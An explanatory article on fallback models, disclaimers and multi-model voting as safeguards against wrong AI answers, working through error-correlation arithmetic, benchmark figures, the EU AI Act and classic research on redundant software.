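# Fallback models, disclaimers and multi-model consensus as safeguards against unreliable AI outputs

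## What fallback models, disclaimers and model consensus are meant to do

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give false answers as fluently as true ones. The operator (the company, hospital or agency that offers the model to its users) can seldom fix this inside the model, so it adds safeguards around the model. One is a fallback model, which answers in place of the primary model (the one that answers by default) when a check flags the request or the primary model is unavailable. Another is consensus, in which the operator puts the same question to several models and uses their agreement to pick an answer or decide whether to trust one. The cheapest is a disclaimer, a notice to users that an AI answer may be wrong or is not professional advice.

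None of these safeguards makes the primary model more reliable. A second model helps only if it does not make the same error, and a disclaimer helps only if the user reads it and checks the output. Neither condition is guaranteed, and much of the research on these safeguards measures how often they hold.

### Compensating controls

Auditors and security engineers call this sort of safeguard a compensating control, meaning a measure that an organisation adds because it cannot fully fix the main weakness. In accounting, the weakness is often a shortage of people. A large company has one employee approve payments and another record them, so that neither can steal unnoticed. A company with two people in its accounts office may not manage that, and might have the owner go through the bank statements instead. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a public company's financial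 controls, requires the auditor to judge whether such alternatives are effective. They count in the company's favour only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement, which is an error large enough to matter to investors. The owner's check, for example, would have to be more than a quarterly glance at the balance.

The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the PCI Security Standards Council's rulebook for businesses that handle card data, gives the fullest definition of a compensating control. A business may use one when a legitimate and documented technical or commercial constraint stops it from meeting a requirement as written. The council's example is a security flaw that attackers can reach over the network and for which the vendor has not yet released an update. The business cannot patch the flaw, but it can isolate that part of its network,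 admit only the devices that need access, and monitor all traffic to the weak point.

In a counterexample from the same document, a business that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot make up for it with strict rules on password complexity or by locking accounts after failed attempts. Someone listening in on the network can read a complex password as easily as a simple one. A substitute has to address the same risk as the missing protection.

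Compensating controls often protect old systems that nobody can update, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* explains. In *All About INFI*, O'Connor and Bloomfield, two of the council's managers, say that neither poor planning nor the wish to please customers justifies using one.

A hospital that licenses a language model is in much the same position as the business with the unpatched flaw. It cannot retrain the model, and the developer has no update that would end false answers. Neither standard was written for chatbots, but their criteria apply well here. The hospital can ask whether a safeguard acts on the actual risk, whether it is precise enough to catch the errors that matter, and whether it works in that particular setting. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that no given control will work in every environment, and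 it has assessors examine each control again every year.

### How often leading models guess wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark of factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model may answer or decline each question. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or not attempted. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the correct one.

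In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guesses wrongly in 59% of those cases and GPT-6.2 Sol in 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

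The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is smaller than this rate, so GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong less than 59% of the time. For some models, that share can be calculated from the published figures, because the benchmark's net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the table, "about" marks a value calculated this way.

| Model and effort setting | Correct, out of all questions | Wrong, out of responses that were not correct | Wrong, out of all questions |
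|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers, because Argon declines nearly every question it can't answer correctly. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on the firm's list, at 8%.

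These numbers are a limited guide to how a working chatbot performs, for two reasons. First, the questions are deliberately hard. The firm removed those that models had largely mastered from the October 2026 version, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. Second, the benchmark tests knowledge stored in the model, whereas many chatbots can look things up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that search is only a partial remedy, because a model has to know enough to search for the right thing. When the firm launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The leading models have improved a good deal since then, but the best-informed of them still gives a wrong answer to roughly one in eight of the hard questions.

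### Three failures that call for different safeguards

An AI service can fail by giving a wrong answer, by giving an answer that helps someone do harm, or by being down and giving no answer. Harmful answers are usually dangerous because they are correct, as with working instructions for an attack on a computer network. Because of this risk, Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

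Outages are easy to handle with a fallback model because software can detect an error or timeout and send the request to another model, without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer. For harmful requests, the operator needs a check that recognises them and can then pass them to a model that is less capable in the dangerous field. Anthropic's Claude models have a system of this type. Consensus does little to stop harmful requests, since three models may well agree on an answer that is correct and dangerous. A disclaimer does nothing to stop them, because the person who wanted the instructions still receives them and has no reason to heed the notice.

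All three safeguards can be said to deal with wrong answers to some extent. Each is weakest at this task because a wrong answer, unlike a crashed server, gives no obvious sign of failure.

### One question through each safeguard

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot how much of a certain drug to give a patient with failing kidneys. The right answer is 5 mg. The primary model comes up with 10 mg, the dose for someone whose kidneys are healthy. (The case is invented and the numbers belong to no real drug.)

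If the hospital has a fallback model, its usefulness depends on the trigger, the check that decides when the second model takes over. The trigger can examine the question. For example, a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, recognises a question about dosing, and the software sends it to a model with better medical knowledge. The trigger can also examine the answer. If the primary model writes 10 mg, the software estimates how confident the model is, and if the estimate falls below a set threshold, it discards the answer and asks the second model. Either way, the nurse sees only one answer, and it is correct if the second model gives 5 mg.

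This can fail in several ways. A model that has mixed up two doses may assign high confidence to the wrong one, so its confidence stays above the threshold and the system returns 10 mg. The second model may have learned the same wrong dose from the same texts. The trigger may also flag a question that the primary model would have answered correctly, and this false positive does harm whenever the second model is weaker.

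With consensus, the hospital's software sends the question to three models at once. If they return 10 mg, 5 mg and 5 mg, the software shows the nurse the majority answer, 5 mg. A more cautious hospital could require all three to agree and otherwise send the question to a pharmacist, accepting a longer wait to avoid a wrong dose. The software first has to determine which answers count as the same, which is not straightforward when one is "5 mg twice a day" and another is "10 mg daily".

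If two of the three models make the kidney mistake, the vote returns 10 mg even though the third model had the dose right. If the third model was the hospital's best, the hospital would have done better to use that model alone. The unanimity rule still catches the problem, but it fails if all three models make the mistake, and the wrong dose then appears to have the support of three sources. How often models share a mistake like this depends on error correlation, the extent to which they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

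A disclaimer leaves the "10 mg" on the nurse's screen and adds a line beneath it, such as "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", which the chatbot Hugging Chat displayed in February 2024. In a collection of design examples, Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* presents this notice as a way to reduce over-reliance (following AI advice when it is wrong). The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Microsoft adds that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them on their actual users. One difficulty is that the same line would appear under a correct dose, so it doesn't help the nurse tell a bad dose from a good one. Taking the line seriously would mean looking up every dose, and it has no effect if she has stopped noticing it.

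The fallback model and the vote act before the nurse sees an answer, so when they succeed she never learns that there was an error. The disclaimer leaves the model's answer unchanged, so she has to correct any error herself.

### The recovery block

In the early 1970s, software engineers faced a version of this problem, and Brian Randell, at Newcastle, devised the recovery block, which builds a backup into a program. Engineers already knew how to duplicate hardware in case a component broke. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of his 1975 paper, addresses the harder problem of faults that designers had unknowingly left in the software.

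Lecture notes from the University of Pisa summarize the scheme as "ensure T, by P, else by Q, else error." The computer first saves the values of any shared variables that the block alters. It then runs the primary program P and applies an acceptance test T to the result. If the result passes, the block ends. If it fails, the computer restores the saved values, undoing P's changes, and runs the alternate program Q, whose result has to pass the same test. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error.

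The hospital's first safeguard has the same structure, with the primary model as P, the fallback model as Q and the trigger as T, at least in the version where the trigger examines the answer. The comparison fails for T. An engineer can test whether a program has sorted a list by reading through the list once, but nobody can test "10 mg" that way without already knowing the correct dose.

Consensus comes from a rival design called N-version software, in which several separately written programs compute the same thing and a decision algorithm looks for two or more outputs that agree. Avižienis, a computer scientist who worked on this approach, says the two designs differ mainly in how they reach a decision. An acceptance test has to be written for each service, while the comparison of outputs is generic. This partly explains why consensus appeals to AI operators, who have no acceptance test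 for most of the questions people ask.

Even with a perfect acceptance test, a recovery block fails on any input that defeats every alternate, and a vote goes wrong when enough versions make the same mistake. Engineers knew about this problem by 1983, when a NASA report on recovery blocks included a section on the effect of correlated faults.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law also mentions backups but does not require them. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A developer who reaches the required robustness by other means therefore needs no second model, and a fail-safe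 plan doesn't have to involve one either. Recital 75 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens, which would cover a chatbot that stopped answering dose questions.

Article 15 also requires something similar to a disclaimer. Developers must state a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A stated error rate is more informative than a warning that content may be false, but a nurse using a chat window is unlikely to have the instructions in front of her.

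The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) stresses that these duties cover only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

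### What different kinds of evidence can show

Because there is no legal duty to use these safeguards, the case for them depends on whether they work. Researchers can use the models' accuracy and the correlation between their errors to calculate the most that a second model or a vote could improve results. They measure the actual values with benchmark tests, in which they put the same questions to many models, count how often all of them fail, and check whether the combination beats the best single model. Benchmarks don't include the people who use the outputs, such as nurses, so researchers also run experiments in which some people see a warning and others do not, and compare how often each group follows a wrong answer.

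Operators' reports on deployed systems can show how often a trigger fires and how many harmless requests it flags by mistake, though operators choose what to publish. Audits of chatbots can show how often a disclaimer appears. Court rulings settle who bears the loss when someone relied on a false answer despite a disclaimer, but not whether the disclaimer changed what anyone did.

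## How much a second model or a warning can help in theory

Calculations of how much a second opinion can help go back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries. The same arithmetic applies to panels of AI models, and a simpler version applies to fallback models and disclaimers. The error rates in the examples below are hypothetical. Most examples assume a model that answers 10% of questions wrongly, so that the safeguards can be compared.

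### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two premises. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. If both premises hold, a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to decide correctly, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the correct answer, where more tosses make it more likely that the majority come up correct.

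If three models each err independently 10% of the time, their majority answer is wrong on 2.8% of questions. The chance that two particular models err while the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. There are three such pairs, which makes 2.7%, and all three err together another 0.1% of the time. With five such models, the majority would be wrong on 0.9% of questions.

For questions with more than two possible answers, 2.8% is a maximum, because two wrong models can give different answers. If the hospital's three models return 10 mg, 20 mg and 5 mg, no dose has a majority and someone has to resolve the tie.

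The premise about accuracy matters as much as the one about independence. If each model errs 60% of the time, a majority vote of three errs more often, 64.8% of the time. Voting can also increase errors when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model errs on 2% of questions and two others on 20% each, all independently. The two weaker models can outvote the strong one, and the majority is wrong on 4.6% of questions, more than twice the strong model's error rate. A better rule would give the strong model's vote more weight. With these numbers, the best rule is to follow the strong model every time, because it is right about three times in four even when the other two agree against it.

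### Why models that never communicate can still err together

Language models that run separately and never see each other's answers are still not independent, because their training texts overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with human voters, who can all be misled by the same witness even when a secret ballot stops them from influencing one another.

One way to keep using the theorem is to group questions by these common causes and apply it within each group, where the remaining errors may be independent. But the voters then have to be right more often than not in every group, including the one where the evidence is misleading.

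Suppose that the training texts are misleading on 10% of questions, where each model errs 64% of the time, and that each model errs 4% of the time on the other 90%. Each model's overall error rate is then 10%. A majority vote of three models is wrong on 7.5% of questions, and a vote of five does no better. As the panel grows further, its error rate climbs back towards the 10% of a single model, because the majority in a large panel is almost always wrong on the misleading questions and almost always right on the rest.

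### The shared-error rate of two models

The size of the problem can be calculated for two models from their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and their error correlation, ρ. Score each model 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right. Multiplying the two scores gives 1 only when both models are wrong, so the average of the product is the share of questions on which they fail together. The covariance of the scores is that share minus p₁p₂, which is what chance alone would produce. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a score of this kind has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

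shared-error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that judge the same true-or-false claims. If both models are wrong about a false claim, both have accepted it, so a shared error on a false claim is always a false agreement. On an open question, two models can be wrong in different ways, so false agreement may be rarer than shared error.

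If both models err on 10% of questions, the first term is 1% and the square root is 0.09. When ρ = 0, both models are wrong on 1% of questions. When ρ = 0.4, the second term adds 3.6 percentage points, so both are wrong on 4.6%.

The shared-error rate can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because both models can't be wrong on a question that the better one gets right. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of questions, but this rises to 5% if the weaker model also fails on every question the better one gets wrong. The two error rates alone therefore aren't enough to judge how useful one model is as a check on the other, because the shared-error rate could be ten times what independence implies.

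They also calculate what share of the better model's errors a second model exposes by disagreeing. For two models with 10% error rates, that share is 90% at ρ = 0 and 54% at ρ = 0.4. It falls to zero at the upper limit of ρ.

A second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's can still be a worse safeguard if it makes more of them. Suppose the hospital replaces its second model with one that cuts the correlation from 0.4 to 0.25 but errs 20% of the time instead of 10%. The shared-error rate rises from 4.6% to 5.0%, because the higher error rate outweighs the lower correlation.

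### Using agreement to decide which answers to trust

An operator can also use a second model to decide when to consult a person. Suppose the hospital puts yes-or-no questions to two models with 10% error rates and refers every disagreement to a pharmacist. If the errors are independent, the models agree on 82% of questions, and 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.4, the models agree on 89% of questions, and 5.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. The system may look better in the correlated case because the pharmacist has fewer questions to review, but the error rate among agreed answers is more than four times as high.

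For three models the calculation needs a further assumption about how their errors overlap. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of three language models that predict share prices, uses a standard one. Each question has its own level of difficulty, drawn from a bell-shaped or U-shaped range called a beta distribution, and the models then err independently at that level. As correlation rises from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the majority falls steadily from Condorcet's value to that of a single model. With the illustrative 10% error rate, the assumption gives these results for yes-or-no questions:

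| Outcome for three models | Errors independent | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Not unanimous | 27.0% | 16.2% |

Most of the benefit of voting disappears at a correlation of 0.4. Requiring unanimity still helps, but wrong answers that pass the check are about 28 times as common as they would be with independent models.

Whether unanimity is worth the extra referrals depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyses panels that approve or reject proposals. Requiring every vote for approval lets few bad proposals through but rejects more good ones, while requiring only one vote does the reverse. The best threshold becomes stricter as bad proposals become more common or more harmful. Correlation between the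 models' errors weakens the protection that both rules provide, and as it approaches 1, the results of every threshold approach those of asking one model.

Showing users the votes can also make them doubt a reliable panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often an ideal panel looks divided. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. A nurse who took every split as a warning sign would doubt this panel most of the time. A unanimous mistake would be very rare in such a panel, but a user cannot tell from the votes whether the advisers are independent.

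### The effective number of votes

A common way to express the loss from correlation is to ask how many independent voters would carry as much information as the panel. The calculation starts from the share of models that are right, which varies by chance from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share. For k independent models with error rate p it is p(1−p)/k, and correlation multiplies it by 1+(k−1)φ, where φ is the average error correlation over all pairs. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), this multiplier comes from work on correlated juries in 1989 and 1992. The correlated panel has the same variance as a smaller panel of independent voters, whose size is:

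effective number of votes = k/(1+(k−1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, to panels of models that grade text. When k is very large, the denominator is close to kφ, so the result stays near 1/φ however many more models the operator adds.

| Models in the panel | Effective votes at φ = 0.1 | Effective votes at φ = 0.4 |
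|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

At φ = 0.4, going from 3 models to 9 triples the cost and adds less than half an effective vote. The formula works best when all pairs of models have about the same correlation. It measures the spread of the votes, not their accuracy, so an operator can't get an error rate by putting 2.5 voters into Condorcet's theorem.

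For an error rate, researchers need a fuller model of where the correlation comes from. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score on each question, made up of a part common to all models and a part of its own. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. Adding models averages out their individual parts but never the common part, so a floor remains under the panel's error rate:

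error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors. For models that err 10% of the time, an error correlation of 0.4 corresponds to r of about 0.69 and a floor of about 6%. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no way of combining the votes can get below this floor. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore remove less than half of one model's errors.

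### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Another limit holds without any assumption about difficulty or hidden scores. It applies to any system that returns one of its models' answers, whether it uses a majority vote, a router (software that decides which model should handle each question), or a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and passes some questions on to a stronger one.

If every model in the pool answers a question wrong, a system that picks one of their answers will be wrong too. If such questions make up a share β of the total, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1−β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that this ceiling was already known for older kinds of classifiers. The ceiling also applies to a debate between models, provided the debate ends with an answer that one of them gave.

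The most a system can gain over the best single model is therefore that model's error rate minus β. If the best model errs on 10% of questions and all models fail together on 4%, perfect selection would raise accuracy by 6 percentage points, from 90% to 96%. Reaching 96% would require choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gives one, which a majority vote can't guarantee. Adding a model to the pool can never raise β, because a question counts toward β only if every model gets it wrong. But it can easily make the vote less accurate, as happened when the two weak models outvoted the strong one.

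Chen proposes using the ceiling as a test before building anything. The operator gives every model the same representative set of questions with known answers and counts the questions that all the models get wrong. Suppose there are 8 out of 200. The observed rate is 4%, but with so few cases the true rate could be lower. A standard statistical bound puts it above about 2% with 95% confidence, so the operator can be fairly sure that no router or vote will exceed 98% accuracy on questions of this kind. If the best model already scores 97%, a router can add at most about one percentage point, which may not justify its cost.

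### Why pairwise correlations cannot determine β

The pairwise error correlations that researchers often report do not determine β for three or more models, because they do not show how often the other models also fail when two do. The two invented pools below show how much β can differ. In both, each of three models errs 10% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.4.

| Share of questions on which | Pool A | Pool B |
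|---|---|---|
| no model is wrong | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| exactly one model is wrong | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| exactly two models are wrong | 13.8% | 0% |
| all three models are wrong (β) | 0% | 4.6% |

In Pool A, some model always has the right answer, so the ceiling is 100%. But on yes-or-no questions, two models that fail together outvote the third, so the majority is wrong 13.8% of the time, more often than a single model. Pool B has a lower ceiling, 95.4%, and a majority vote reaches it. Both pools have the same pairwise correlations and the same effective number of votes, 1.7, so an operator who knew only those figures could not tell whether voting would halve the error rate or increase it by more than a third.

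Chen uses a more extreme case to prove that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. If three models each err half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three may fail together on a quarter of questions or never.

The problem gets worse as the pool grows. Suppose that every model gets the same 4% of questions wrong, perhaps because the accepted reference works are out of date, and that each model errs independently on 6.25% of the rest. Each model's error rate is again 10%, and the pairwise correlation is 0.375. β stays above 4% no matter how many models the operator adds. But someone who put only the error rates and the correlation into the hidden-score model that Turkmen and colleagues use would predict that β falls towards zero, because in that model every question is answered correctly by at least one AI model once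 the pool is large enough. This estimate of β is exact for two models and increasingly optimistic for larger pools, so the operator has to count the joint failures directly.

### Writing a new answer instead of choosing one

The proof of the ceiling assumes that the system returns one of the answers it already has. A model that reads several candidate answers and writes a new one isn't bound by the ceiling, because it can be right when all the candidates are wrong. For example, one candidate may set up a calculation correctly but make a mistake at the end, while another makes its mistake at the start. A model that reads both could combine the correct parts.

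Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to synthesize an answer from eight solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The model exceeded the ceiling in one of twelve comparisons. In that comparison, at least one of the eight solutions was correct 16.1% of the time, and the trained model was correct 17.0% of the time. The margin is less than one percentage point on a contest of 30 problems. In the other eleven comparisons, the model stayed below the ceiling.

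A model that answers correctly after reading only wrong candidates may have solved the problem itself, without using them. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this with a small language model by comparing two uses of one extra attempt. The model reached the right answer 15.5% of the time when it read four wrong candidates and 27.7% of the time when it saw only the problem, so the wrong candidates did more harm than good. The difference was only about 20 problems, and larger models may behave differently. In a constructed task where two wrong candidates each held half of the information needed, the same model combined them correctly 77% of the time and never succeeded without them. Combining partial answers is therefore possible, but to tell whether it is happening, an operator has to compare the results with those of a fresh attempt. A fresh attempt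 in effect adds one more candidate to the pool, and the ceiling applies to the enlarged pool.

### The error that a fallback model leaves

A fallback system usually has two models and a trigger, and its remaining error has three sources. Let p be the primary model's error rate, t the share of its errors that the trigger catches, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of correct answers that the trigger flags. The backup model's error rate is q₁ on questions where the trigger catches an error and q₂ on questions where it flags a correct answer.

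Follow 1,000 questions through an illustrative system with p = 0.10, t = 0.6, f = 0.05 and q₂ = 0.08. The primary model gets 100 questions wrong. The trigger misses 40 of these, and the user receives the wrong answers. It passes the other 60 to the backup, which gets a share q₁ of them wrong. The trigger also flags 45 of the 900 correct answers, and the backup replaces about 4 of those with wrong ones. Written as a formula, the sum is:

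remaining error = p(1−t) + p·t·q₁ + (1−p)·f·q₂

If q₁ is 0.5, the backup fails on 30 of the 60 questions and the system's error rate is 7.4%. If q₁ is 0.08, the rate is 4.8%. The trigger is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the backup does on questions the primary model got wrong.

q₁ is probably higher than q₂, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. For example, if both models err on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the formula for two models gives the backup an error rate of 46% on questions the primary model gets wrong, but only 6% on those it gets right. With the same trigger, and assuming that the errors it catches are typical, the system's error rate is 7.0%. The backup's average error rate of 10% would therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps here.

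The trigger and the backup can't make up for each other's failures. Even a perfect backup would leave wrong answers on the 4% of questions where this trigger misses an error. If q₁ is 0.5 across all the primary model's errors, a perfect trigger would still leave 5% of questions wrong, the all-wrong rate for the two models.

A fallback can also raise the error rate. Suppose the backup is a weaker model, with q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.3, and the trigger flags 20% of correct answers. The trigger still catches 60% of errors, but the system's error rate rises from 10% to 13.6%, because for every 1,000 questions the backup spoils 54 correct answers and repairs only 18 wrong ones. Chen reaches the same condition in an analysis of cascades, where passing questions on raises accuracy only if the second model is more accurate than the first on those questions. A trigger that flags right and wrong answers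 at the same rate is no better than choosing which questions to pass on at random.

### What a warning trades away

The effect of a disclaimer depends entirely on which answers users accept. Suppose that without a warning, users act on 80% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, so they can spot some mistakes. Suppose also that a notice under every answer makes them slightly more suspicious of all answers, and these figures fall to 70% and 80%.

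With a 10% error rate, the wrong answers that users act on fall from 8% of all queries to 7%, while the right answers that they reject rise from 9% to 18%. The warning reduces over-reliance, but users reject nine more right answers for each wrong answer it stops them acting on, because acceptance falls equally for both and right answers are nine times as common.

The warning is still worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For a nurse who responds to doubt by looking up the dose, a needless rejection takes a couple of minutes, while a wrong dose could kill. But for a patient correctly advised to go to hospital, rejecting the advice is the dangerous mistake. The calculation also treats every rejected wrong answer as a success, even though the user still has to find the right one elsewhere.

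A warning would do better if it appeared mainly under wrong answers. Suppose the hospital uses the trigger from the fallback example to display the notice under 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the notice lowers acceptance by the same 10 points wherever it appears. Users then act on wrong answers in 7.4% of queries and reject right ones in 9.45%. This notice prevents fewer errors than one that appears everywhere, but for each error prevented, users reject less than one additional right answer on average, instead of nine. This assumes that users treat answers without a notice as they did before. If they start to take a missing notice as a sign of approval, they may accept more of the wrong answers that the trigger misses.

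## Measurements of how often different programs and models fail together

How much a second model helps depends on how correlated its errors are with the first model's, and the examples so far have assumed that correlation. In the 1980s, researchers first measured how often separately built systems fail together, using ordinary computer programs. Some aircraft and railway control systems already ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. The argument for such designs, including the N-version software Avižienis worked on, was based on the belief that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

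### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

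Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Shared teaching is an unlikely explanation, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved versions from both universities. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those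 cases.

Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while a majority of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, roughly 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the majority would have failed on only about one input in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the voting system's safety.

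### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students at UCLA repeatedly criticized the experiment. Nearly five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics put the result down to casual programming by students and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the resulting failure rates were far lower than those UCLA had published for its own experiments. (They conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair, since UCLA may have picked difficult inputs.)

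The critics also pointed to a UCLA flight-control study with six versions, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that UCLA had tested whether the versions failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test this on 20 versions of another program and also rejected independence.

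Another objection, which has more force for AI systems, is that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed and so could not win the vote. They replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is required. That is fair for a missile defence, but if a hospital sends every disagreement to a pharmacist, two different wrong doses are much less dangerous than the same wrong dose twice.

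The size of the effect may also be unusual. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the interceptor program combines many conditions with "or". If one condition is true, an error in another doesn't change the result, so the same inputs hide or expose unrelated faults in different versions. Bishop calls the task "something of a 'worst case'" for this masking, which could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred.

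Masking can't be the full explanation, though. NASA's 20 versions computed an aircraft's acceleration from sensor readings, a task in which little masking can occur, yet majority voting among three versions was only about 4 times as reliable as a single version. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter development rules, the improvement was about 13 times, or 58 times when the voting system could also correct errors along the way. Bishop attributes most of the difference to better programs with fewer faults in common.

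### Why independent teams fail on the same inputs

A mathematical explanation was already available. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program fails on it. This number measures how hard the input is. If an operator picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

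probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate, and p² is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than p², even if neither was copied from the other.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

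The effect is far larger when failures are rare and a few inputs cause most of them. In one of their hypothetical examples, a program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The error correlation is only about 0.03, yet two programs fail together roughly 145 times as often as independent ones would, and it takes 17 versions to reach the reliability that the independence formula predicts for five. A correlation that looks negligible can therefore invalidate a safety calculation for a very reliable system.

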